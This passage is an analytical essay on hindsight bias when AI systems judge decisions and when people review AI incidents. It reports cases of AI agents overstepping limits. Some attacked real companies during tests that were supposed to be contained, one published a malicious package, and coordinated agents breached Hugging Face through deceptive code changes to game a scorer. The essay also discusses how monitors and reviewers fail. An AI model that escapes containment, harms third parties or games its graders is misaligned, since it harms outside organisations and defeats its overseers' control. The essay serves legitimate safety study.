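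| Model | Date effect (points) | False-date effect (points) | Gets the year right from masked data | Recall of outcomes ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% | June 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% | October 2025 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.2 | 38.5 | not measurable | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.7 | 34.6 | 26% | December 2024 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% | November 2024 |
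| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.4 | 18.7 | 49% | September 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% | December 2023 |

All six models from 2026 reacted to the date alone, as did four of the five from 2025. Three models from 2024 showed a measurable effect, but none of them reacted to the date alone. Both figures for Llama 3.1 70B are indistinguishable from zero, yet it remembered many outcomes, so a model can know outcomes without the date prompting it to use them in this task. Jia doesn't know why newer models react to the date. Their training methods have changed, but their training data also extend further.

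Memory is a likely explanation for the date effect. If memory is the cause, the effect should disappear for months that a model can't remember. For the 2026 models, adding a date from after their recall ended changed the share of predicted falls by no more than about 7 points.

It is less clear that the models were using knowledge of what happened *later*. The date can lead a model to draw on information about the months that followed, but also on news that was public at the time, which belongs in the information set. For example, someone reading the economic figures in September 2008 would have known that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had just failed. The false dates show that what a model has learned about a period can override the data, but they don't show whether it used news from the time or knowledge of later events. Jia describes the leak as knowledge of the period, not necessarily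 a lookup of the result.

The last column shows when each model's recall ends, which matters to anyone who wants to use only events a judge can't know about. These dates varied by 22 months between models and were often earlier than the company's stated cutoff, by up to eight months. GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, but its stated cutoff was December 2025. The date effect can also depend on how a company runs a model. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B's same weights at higher numerical precision, the effect fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Testing the exact set-up is affordable, since an audit cost only $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model.

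HindsightBench measures how models form hypotheses, not how they judge other people's decisions. A model acting as a judge might use its memory less when it has someone's reasoning to assess, or more because it is looking for mistakes. Still, the results show that a date can change how a model interprets the same evidence, so there is reason to doubt its estimate of an earlier risk.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

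Telling a model to "use only what was known in September 2008" may not stop it from using later knowledge. Jia cites a 2026 study by Zehan Li and colleagues, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, as finding that such instructions leave a 52% performance gap compared with real ignorance. Jia's citation doesn't specify what the percentage is measured against, so it shouldn't be read as the share of hindsight that would remain in another task. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu also found that models still recalled later values when instructed to respect a historical cutoff.

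Similarly, Fischhoff's students lowered their estimates only slightly when he told them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Hindsight is easier to measure in people, because researchers can compare those who know the outcome with others who don't. The nearest equivalent for a model is an older model whose training ended before the event. But the older model may also be worse at the task, so a difference between the two can reflect ability as well as hindsight.

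Models have trouble ignoring later events when told to, but they readily accept a false date. If someone labels data from a calm month as coming from a crisis, many models describe a crisis. An instruction that names a date may therefore backfire by prompting the judge to use its knowledge of a period it is supposed to know little about.

### Judging a trade from September 2008

Suppose a company asks a model in 2026 to rate a fund manager's decision from 1 to 10. On Friday, 12 September 2008, she wrote a memo explaining why she was keeping her clients' money in shares instead of moving it to cash. Her evidence supported a 20% chance of a crash. The shares would lose 12 in a crash and gain 4 otherwise, while cash would stay at 0. The expected value of keeping the shares was 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8, so her decision was good, but only slightly better than holding cash. (The manager and the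 figures are invented.) Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the following Monday, and share prices fell sharply that autumn.

If the file includes the fund's losses, it reveals the outcome to the judge. Suppose this doubles the odds the judge gives to a crash, which was the average effect on Fischhoff's students. The judge's estimate of the risk then rises from 20% to 33%, the expected value falls to −1.3, and the judge marks down a good decision.

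Even if the losses are removed from the file, the date can still reveal the outcome. The judge has learned from thousands of articles that September 2008 was the start of a disaster, so it may put the risk above the 25% break-even point without mentioning anything that happened after the memo. Removing the date too may not be enough. GPT-5.5 identified the year from economic data alone for practically every month from 2005 to 2024, and a memo about mortgage lenders contains more clues than a table of statistics.

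The company could run several versions and get scores like these:

| What the judge reads | Score |
|---|---|
| Memo, date and losses | 3 |
| Memo and date | 4 |
| Memo without the date | 6 |
| Memo with the date changed to March 2014 | 7 |

Removing the losses raised the manager's score by only one point, but this understates the effect of knowing the outcome, because the judge probably knew it already. Removing the date as well raised her score by another two. Part of that difference could be fair, if the date reminded the judge of warnings the manager should have read that week. The last row shows that changing a label can raise her score even when her reasoning is the same. So the 4 from the version without the losses is not a rating of her decision by what was knowable at the time, even though nothing in the file is later than the decision. The 6 is closer, but only if the judge didn't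 work out the date.

The second route also complicates any experiment that changes only the outcome. If a researcher replaced the losses with an invented profit, the score might hardly change, because the judge's training data covers what happened to share prices in 2008. That wouldn't show that outcomes have no effect on the judge's scores. Such an experiment needs invented decisions, or decisions made after the judge's training data ends.

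An AI agent's decision from last week meets that condition. The judge can't have learned the result in training, though it might find the result through web search, which some companies turn on by default. If the case becomes well known, later models may be trained on accounts of it, so a company that gives the same file to a newer judge next year could get a harsher verdict.

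## Hindsight in safety reviews of AI incidents

A company that investigates an accident involving an AI agent has to judge whether the agent decided well, estimate how likely similar harm is in future, and choose what to change. Hindsight can distort all three. Reviewers tend to judge the run that went wrong too harshly and to worry too little about the runs that didn't.

Two cases from July 2026 raise both problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. OpenAI found that its agents, while trying to pass a cybersecurity test, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets.

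### Warning signs in uneventful runs

Companies usually review a run because it ended badly. Suppose investigators read the logs of many incidents and find the same warning sign, such as a burst of failed commands, in 90% of them. It looks like something anyone should have acted on. But suppose the sign also appears in 30% of normal runs, and only one run in 1,000 ends in an incident. These invented rates give the following numbers for 100,000 runs:

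| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign present** | 90 | 29,970 | 30,060 |
| **Sign absent** | 10 | 69,930 | 69,940 |

Of the 30,060 runs with the sign, 90 (0.3%) end in an incident, so an engineer who saw the sign and expected no incident would have been right 99.7% of the time. Investigators who read only the 100 incident files can't calculate this rate because they see only the first column.

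The sign is still informative, because the risk without it is about 0.014%, roughly a twentieth as high. Stopping every run with the sign means stopping 334 runs for each incident prevented, which is worthwhile if an incident is more than 334 times as bad as a stopped run. Losing a customer database could easily be that bad. A reviewer can therefore fault someone for ignoring the sign, but only after making this comparison, not just because the sign came before the accident.

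Another problem is that reviewers of a single failed run can choose the warning sign after reading the log. If 20 harmless oddities each appear independently in 30% of runs, the average run contains six of them, and 99.9% of runs contain at least one.

Lists of incidents also leave out the normal runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The list shows that such behaviour isn't a one-off, but without normal runs for comparison, it can't show which signs would have predicted it.

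OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the base rate needed to interpret one of its findings. No model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test. Agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from this unsolved group. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

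### Severity, and rules written for the last accident

As described earlier, doctors reviewing the same care judge it more harshly when the injury is permanent. Luck can affect the severity of an AI incident just as much as it affects the severity of an injury. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. If removal had taken a day, the damage might have been far worse and the model would have looked more reckless, although its decision would have been the same.

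People also look harder for mistakes when an incident is serious. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. Few minor incidents get that much attention. Serious incidents therefore tend to have more known mistakes, even if the decisions behind them were no worse.

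The obvious remedy after an accident, a rule that would have prevented it, may not prevent the next one. OpenAI applied such a remedy just before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July its staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a service that supplied the agents with software packages. The staff took the service offline, fixed the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed one weakness, and agents went on to exploit another that nobody at the company knew about.

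A remedy for one accident may not help with the next. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were out of bounds. But OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Better checks for accidental internet access also would not have prevented an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately included internet access.

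Testing a remedy on the accident that inspired it also makes the remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says a second model checking the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested. But OpenAI already knew those runs were bad, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either safeguard. The support-desk judge that saw only the final reply also caught many faults, but only because it flagged so many replies, including many good ones.

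### Near misses that look like successes

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't, thanks to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses. In one experiment, participants rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or was saved from a problem only by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and more highly than after a failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. They were more willing to drive if they had heard that it had survived earlier storms.

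A follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who see it as a disaster that didn't happen take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that *almost* happened take more precautions.

The difference is just as large in a calculation. Suppose a developer thinks its agent escapes the test environment in either 1 run in 1,000 or 1 run in 100, with both rates equally likely. Suppose also that half of all escapes cause harm. The agent then escapes and, by luck, harms nobody.

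- **A reviewer who records a harmless escape** should note that this has a probability of 0.5% at the higher rate and 0.05% at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 91%.
- **A reviewer who records only "no harm"** has seen something with a probability of 99.5% at the higher rate and 99.95% at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate *falls* to 49.9%.

So the same run can be strong evidence of danger or very weak evidence of safety, depending on what the reviewer writes down.

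A long period without incidents can also be reassuring if somebody would have noticed one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of its misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, and nobody detected them until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

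Suppose a dangerous model would cause two incidents on average in such a period, and a safe one would cause none. If every incident comes to light, the chance of hearing about none from the dangerous model is about 14%, so a quiet period is about 7 times as likely with the safe model. If only one incident in ten comes to light, that chance rises to 82%, and a quiet period is only about 1.2 times as likely with the safe model. METR's inference was about major incidents, which are harder to overlook, so it is probably closer to the first case.

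### Explaining an action from the operator's position

Safety scientists were studying hindsight in accident reviews long before AI agents existed. David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, who worked on accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine, argued that calling something "human error" should be the start of an investigation. Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* sets out what he calls the *local rationality principle*, which holds that what people did made sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention was. The investigator has to find out why it made sense by reconstructing what the operator could see at each moment, what else was happening and which goals were in conflict.

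This approach can help prevent repeat errors. If a confusing display led one competent nurse to give the wrong dose, it will probably mislead the next, so dismissing the first nurse leaves the danger in place. Cook also pointed out in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that operators' actions are gambles, even when they turn out well, but people tend to notice the gamble only after an accident.

One objection is that this can excuse too much, since even a reckless action can make sense given the actor's beliefs and goals. Explaining why someone skipped a check doesn't show that skipping it was acceptable. To judge that, a reviewer still needs to ask what the available evidence supported. James Reason, another safety researcher, thought that organisations had to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he recommended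 a *substitution test*, in which reviewers ask whether another person with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is probably a mistake.

Reviewers need to adapt these ideas before applying them to AI agents. Dekker assumes that people generally come to work intending to do a good job. A developer can't assume the same of a model whose training may have rewarded cheating. The substitution test also fails if the substitute is another copy of the same model. Over 90% of the 533 OpenAI agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows how common the behaviour was but doesn't excuse it. A fair comparison needs a different decision-maker who is competent and understands the rules.

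AI reviewers may be especially prone to excusing too much. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the records, and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a misleading description. The first AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that even the first account might be too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

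### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Each of Anthropic's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't limit where it could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the machines were in fact online.

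| Model | What it did | Evidence that the target was real | How it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real | Continued each time, in two runs because it decided the real company must be part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Realised that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had to register accounts with outside services | Decided it was in a simulation and never reconsidered |
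| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Found that the machine had no connection to the exercise | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as intended. It thought the models were arguably reasonable to believe they were in a simulation, but it criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish the package. By the end of August its verdict was harsher. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes it as also identifying two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. By then, Anthropic was also analysing the British test. A second incident is legitimate evidence about a model's general tendencies, but it can't change what Mythos 5 knew in the earlier run.

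The models had good reason to believe the prompt at first. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. But being fairly sure isn't enough when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose completing the exercise has a value of 1 and attacking a real company has a value of −1,000. An attack has a positive expected value only if the chance that the target is real is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A model that is 95% sure it's in a simulation should expect a loss of about 49 from attacking, so it should stop.

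On these figures, even a small chance that the registry was real should have been enough to change Mythos 5's decision. That possibility appeared in its reasoning early in the run, so a reviewer can fault the decision without relying on the outcome. Its reasons for dismissing the possibility were also weak. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its internet connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. But people use models after their training data ends, so an unexpectedly late date is normal in real use.

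Opus 4.7 is easier to judge, because it recognised that the company was real and nothing in its instructions suggested the company had agreed to take part. The internal research model responded best of the three, though Anthropic says it also went further than it should have before stopping.

Reviewers can still be unfair to Mythos 5. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that the model reasoned its way past "its own correct conclusion". We know the conclusion was correct because the registry turned out to be real. If models often have the same suspicion in tests that are simulated, dismissing it is usually right, and a model that always stopped would be impossible to test this way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to break-ins, but its July account doesn't include the number of harmless runs in which a model had similar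 doubts. But when the potential harm is this great, a suspicion that is usually wrong can still be a good reason to stop.

Anthropic's own decisions should be judged separately. It ran the models without the usual safeguards against misuse, which it says is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, so it had a clear reason to check the containment beforehand. Trying to reach the internet from a test machine takes almost no effort, and a successful connection would have been a reason to call off the test. Skipping an effective check was therefore a poor decision, and would have been one even if no model had left the environment.

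It is harder to judge how quickly Anthropic should have found the incidents. Rep. Casar's office points out in its letter that the earliest one went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. When Anthropic started a review on 23 July, it identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence was apparently easy to find, but OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier, so Anthropic knew what to look for. A reviewer should blame Anthropic for the delay only to the extent that routine checks would have been worthwhile without that clue.

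### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had clearer instructions. According to METR, each agent was told to break into its target by exploiting one specific weakness, and told that any other method would count as a failure. Some of these tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found the message board, where other agents gave them requests and assignments. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

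Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents did not have the excuse of thinking they were in a simulation. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

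The agents expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, but OpenAI didn't run that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. Their mistaken belief explains why they went to so much trouble, but it doesn't justify the attack, which would have been out of bounds even if they had been right about the scorer.

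Reviewers needed the agents' reasoning to reach that verdict. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. It was reporting on Hugging Face's account, which described an agent that seemed to be cautiously exploring what it could do. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included reasoning, which suggested otherwise. But METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended, and it relied on AI reviewers for much of the analysis.

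OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. In its technical report, it calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents astray. Almost any accident looks like a rare combination if you describe it in enough detail. Future risk depends on how common the general pattern is, and OpenAI's findings suggest that the pattern wasn't so rare. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and both cheating and out-of-bounds probing of their surroundings increased during the training of the main model involved.

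METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so its findings don't settle whether the company acted well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Two of OpenAI's decisions show why such signals should be judged separately.

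On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, but pausing it to investigate would probably have been worthwhile. Cybersecurity tests are supposed to involve hacking, so alerts like this one may be common and usually harmless, like the sign that predicted an incident only 0.3% of the time. But the staff had also found agents communicating and moving beyond their assigned environment.

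The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had taken administrator control of a shared service. It was foreseeable that agents would look for another weakness, even if nobody could have named the one they would find. Yet researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. From the outside, OpenAI seems to have treated a near miss as a solved problem. Starting with a small, closely watched group would have delayed the research but greatly limited the danger.

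OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of the agents' communication, but their own staff had found the board on 27 June. The leaders may therefore have decided reasonably given the information that reached them. OpenAI as a whole did not, because it had the information and could easily have passed it on to them.

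### Blame and risk

Clearing an agent of blame doesn't show that it is safe to use. Suppose a prompt tells an agent that it's in a simulation, which is true 9,999 times in 10,000, and the agent has no way to check. With the values used for Mythos 5, attacking the target has an expected value of about 0.9999 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent decides well every time it attacks. But in a million runs, it would attack a real company about 100 times. Preventing these attacks is worth up to 0.1 per run to the developer, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

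People can also create false beliefs deliberately. A criminal who wants an agent to break into a company can say that the company is fictional and the break-in is a test. An agent that trusts such claims may be acting reasonably on what it was told and still be very easy to misuse. Anthropic makes the related point that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. Its models are less blameworthy because they believed they were in a simulation, but this is hardly reassuring about what they would do if someone lied to them.

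Conversely, a system that made a terrible decision in a test isn't necessarily too dangerous to release. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Both claims come from the developers, and the risk that remains after a hundredfold reduction depends on the original rate. Such a reduction would leave 5,000 attacks in a million runs if the model would otherwise attack in half of them, but only 10 if it would attack in one run in 1,000.

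## Procedures that keep the outcome out of the verdict

Reviewers can try to discount an outcome they already know, or they can judge the decision before learning the outcome. Discounting takes less work, but most attempts have failed. Hiding the outcome works better in principle, although someone else has to prepare the record and may also hide facts that matter.

### Warnings, rewards and practice

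The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers about hindsight bias and ask them to avoid it. In the flood experiment described earlier, 57% of the people who knew about the flood found the city negligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight Bias* reports that a third group knew about the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of that group found the city negligent.

In *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, Gordon (2014) reviewed decades of attempts to reduce the bias. Paying people to be accurate, urging them to try harder and holding them accountable for their answers made no difference. Neither did group discussion, or giving people feedback on their judgments and letting them try again. Gordon attributes the bias mainly to how people make sense of events, rather than to a lack of effort. Experts may be slightly less prone to it, but many studies have found it in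 doctors, accountants and judges.

Instructions may help a little. Fischhoff's students moved slightly in the right direction, and Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people lowered their probabilities when they were asked for a foresight judgment after a hindsight one. So part of hindsight bias may depend on which question people think they are answering. A company can easily ask for a foresight judgment, but it can't rely on that alone.

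### Writing down how else it could have ended

A better-supported remedy is to make reviewers write down why the outcome might have been different. Slovic and Fischhoff used a version of this in 1977, when they asked people how predictable certain scientific results had been. Hindsight bias shrank when people had to consider how the research could have turned out differently.

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues tried to remove the bias in 194 neuropsychologists. Some read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses, while others did so after learning that one of the three was correct. According to Gordon, giving reasons for the other outcomes reduced the bias in several studies, including this one, but has not eliminated it.

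Gordon reports that merely asking people to consider alternatives didn't work in the flood experiment, so reviewers probably need to write them down. A long list can backfire, because people who struggle to think of a tenth alternative conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. The method also failed with professional judges who were evaluating auditors. In medicine, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that considering alternatives improves clinical reasoning.

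The 1977 remedy also has no replication in FORRT's record. For Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the record lists one successful replication, with 608 people and a *d* of 0.40, but it repeated the first experiment, which demonstrates the bias itself.

Someone reviewing an agent that skipped a backup and lost data could write down two or three other endings and what would have led to each. The obvious one is that the update goes through, as it does in 98 of 100 runs. A list doesn't supply that figure, so Gordon suggests combining the reviewer's impression with statistics on similar cases:

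1. Choose a set of comparable events and find out how often each outcome occurred.
2. Estimate the risk in this case by intuition.
3. Ask how well such intuitions have predicted results in the past.
4. Move the estimate towards the average for the comparable events, and move it further if intuition has a poor record.

If the reviewer's intuition puts the risk at 10%, comparable updates fail 2% of the time, and past intuitions had almost no predictive value, the final figure should be close to 2%. Gordon found no tests of this method against hindsight bias, and hindsight could still affect which events seem comparable. But the method suits AI agents unusually well, because a company may have records of thousands of similar runs, while no such data existed for the war in Nepal.

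### Hiding the outcome from people

Courts can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial into stages. Jurors first decide whether the defendant was negligent, and hear about the extent of the injuries only if they have to set damages. That would prevent the severity effect that Caplan and colleagues found. Jurors still know that somebody was hurt, since otherwise there would be no lawsuit. Splitting the trial can also mean calling some witnesses twice.

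Written forecasts fix part of the record before anyone knows the outcome. Robin Hanson called this the obvious solution in a comment on *Hindsight Bias*. Written forecasts directly address the false memories that Fischhoff and Beyth found after President Nixon's trips, because people can look up the numbers they gave instead of having to remember them.

Before any action it can't undo, an AI agent could easily log its options, its estimate of the risk and the checks it made. The estimate may be wrong, and an agent trained on reviewers' verdicts might learn to log whatever number gets it a favorable one. A company can test for both problems over many runs. If an agent logs a 0.5% risk of data loss before each of 1,000 updates, about five updates should destroy data. Twenty losses would be strong evidence that its estimates are too low, even though a single loss would show little.

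### Filtering what an AI judge can read

The prefix view, which ends with the action under review, is the equivalent of sealing the file for an AI judge. The developer also has to remove the final score and any file name or summary written later that reveals the outcome. A weak judge limited to this view may miss what the evidence already implied, as in the mug example.

A judge that can search for information needs a filter on its sources as well. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, built one for testing AI forecasters on questions that have already been settled. Each question has a *simulated date*, and the system's "Temporal Gateway" gives the forecaster only

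visible evidence = {sources dated before the simulated date}

The forecaster searches a fixed archive instead of the live web, so another team can repeat the test later under the same conditions. The archive has 14,141 articles for 345 questions. The main comparison used 120 of those questions and usually set the date halfway between when a question opened and when it resolved.

The gateway controls what a model reads, but the model may already have learned the outcome in training. Chi and colleagues therefore used a second filter, which drops a question for any model whose training data extends past the date the question opened. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all questions right but only 52.7% of those that passed this filter. Outcomes learned in training are a likely reason for the drop, although the remaining questions may also have been harder.

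These are the average accuracies of six models after the second filter:

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge only | 58.7% |
| Search, up to the simulated date | 68.8% |
| Search and a causal graph, up to the day before the question was settled | 74.7% |
| The live web | 88.8% |

The result was 20 points higher with live web access than with date-limited search. The live web contains more articles of every kind, and once a question is settled, it can also contain the answer. So a company that lets its AI judge search freely is probably letting it look up the outcome.

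These tests measured forecasting and did not involve judging decisions. A reviewer could use the same kind of gateway to reconstruct what an agent could have looked up. The gateway would be only as reliable as its dates, since someone may have edited a page after its listed date. The choice of articles can also hint at the outcome. If someone who knows about an accident builds the archive, it may contain ten articles on the component that failed and none on the others.

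### Asking a copy that doesn't know

A language model can query a copy of itself that was never told the outcome, which a person can't do. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach with race and gender as the facts to ignore. They gave two models eight versions of each of 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed to see exactly how each model would answer without those facts.

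The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from those blinded answers, measured in log odds of "yes". A shift of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
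| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, but they also changed individual answers unpredictably. The last row is especially relevant to reviews, because the model had a clean version of the case and still couldn't answer as if it had seen nothing else.

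Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the models received the answer of a properly blinded copy, they mostly adopted it. This brought their answers closer to the blinded ones than any of the instructions had, and the answers no longer significantly favoured any group. But the models rarely consulted a copy on their own. Even when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, it did so in only 24% of cases, and in a third of those calls it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

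A second experiment used 60 disputes to test whether the models favoured the user's side. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that some of the favouritism was deliberate. The procedure still records both answers, so a developer can see when a model overrules its copy.

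The tests of this method didn't cover outcomes, so a company would need to check that it carries over. Outcomes should be easier to remove than gender, because they usually come at the end of a record, while pronouns appear throughout. The developer can also cut the record with ordinary software instead of relying on the model. The extra call takes time and money, and it doesn't reduce parametric hindsight, because the copy has the same weights and therefore the same knowledge of events.

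### Subtracting later knowledge

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to remove remembered events without retraining the large model. They train two small models, one on the material to be forgotten and one on material to be kept. At each word, they correct the large model by the difference between the small ones. If P is the large model's probability for a word, p is the probability from the small model with the unwanted knowledge and q is the probability from the one without it, then

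corrected probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

where α sets the strength of the correction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a judge is completing a sentence about share prices in September 2008 with either "crash" or "recover". The large model gives "crash" odds of 2 to 1. The small model trained on material about the crash gives odds of 4 to 1, and the small model trained without it gives 1 to 2. With α = 1, the correction multiplies the large model's odds by 0.5 / 4 = 1/8, which makes them 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. With α = 0.5, the probability is 41%. With the right α and small models, the correction could exactly reproduce a large model trained without the later material, but only if the two large models differ in the simple way the formula assumes. Nobody has the second large model, so the result can't be checked against it.

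In one test, Merchant and Levy asked the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to suggest companies for a given firm to buy. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named real acquisitions it had memorised. In another test, on two airlines whose fortunes had reversed, the correction made the model rely less on their 2014–16 performance when it picked shares. That test removed old information, so it supports the general technique but isn't a test of hindsight.

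Adding two 4-billion-parameter helpers to a 27-billion-parameter model increases computation by about 30%. Merchant and Levy found that much simpler helpers, which use only short runs of words, also work well and add almost no computation. However, the correction can become noise if the small models use a different text format from the large one. The method also needs the large model's score for every possible next word, which companies seldom provide for closed models. Even if a model no longer names a merger, it may still have learned in a general way that the period ended badly.

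### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes give better answers if they make several estimates and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether this also works for language models. Jhang asked for a single probability in one request and for five, each with a weight, in the other. The study covered five kinds of bias, including hindsight bias, and Jhang published the analysis plan in advance.

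The hindsight test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Sometimes the model knew the outcome and was told to ignore it. In those cases, when giving single estimates, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly *lower* probability than they did in a fresh session without knowing it. Removing that instruction raised Sonnet's answers by 3.9 points. Newer models may therefore respond to such instructions, and even overcorrect. However, Jhang couldn't identify the cause, and an everyday anecdote is far simpler than an incident file.

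Asking for five estimates did not work as a general remedy. Of 45 planned tests across all the biases, some of which did not test a remedy, 11 showed a reliable effect in either direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter, and it was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10.7 points further from 100, but moved Sonnet's answers 4.2 points closer.

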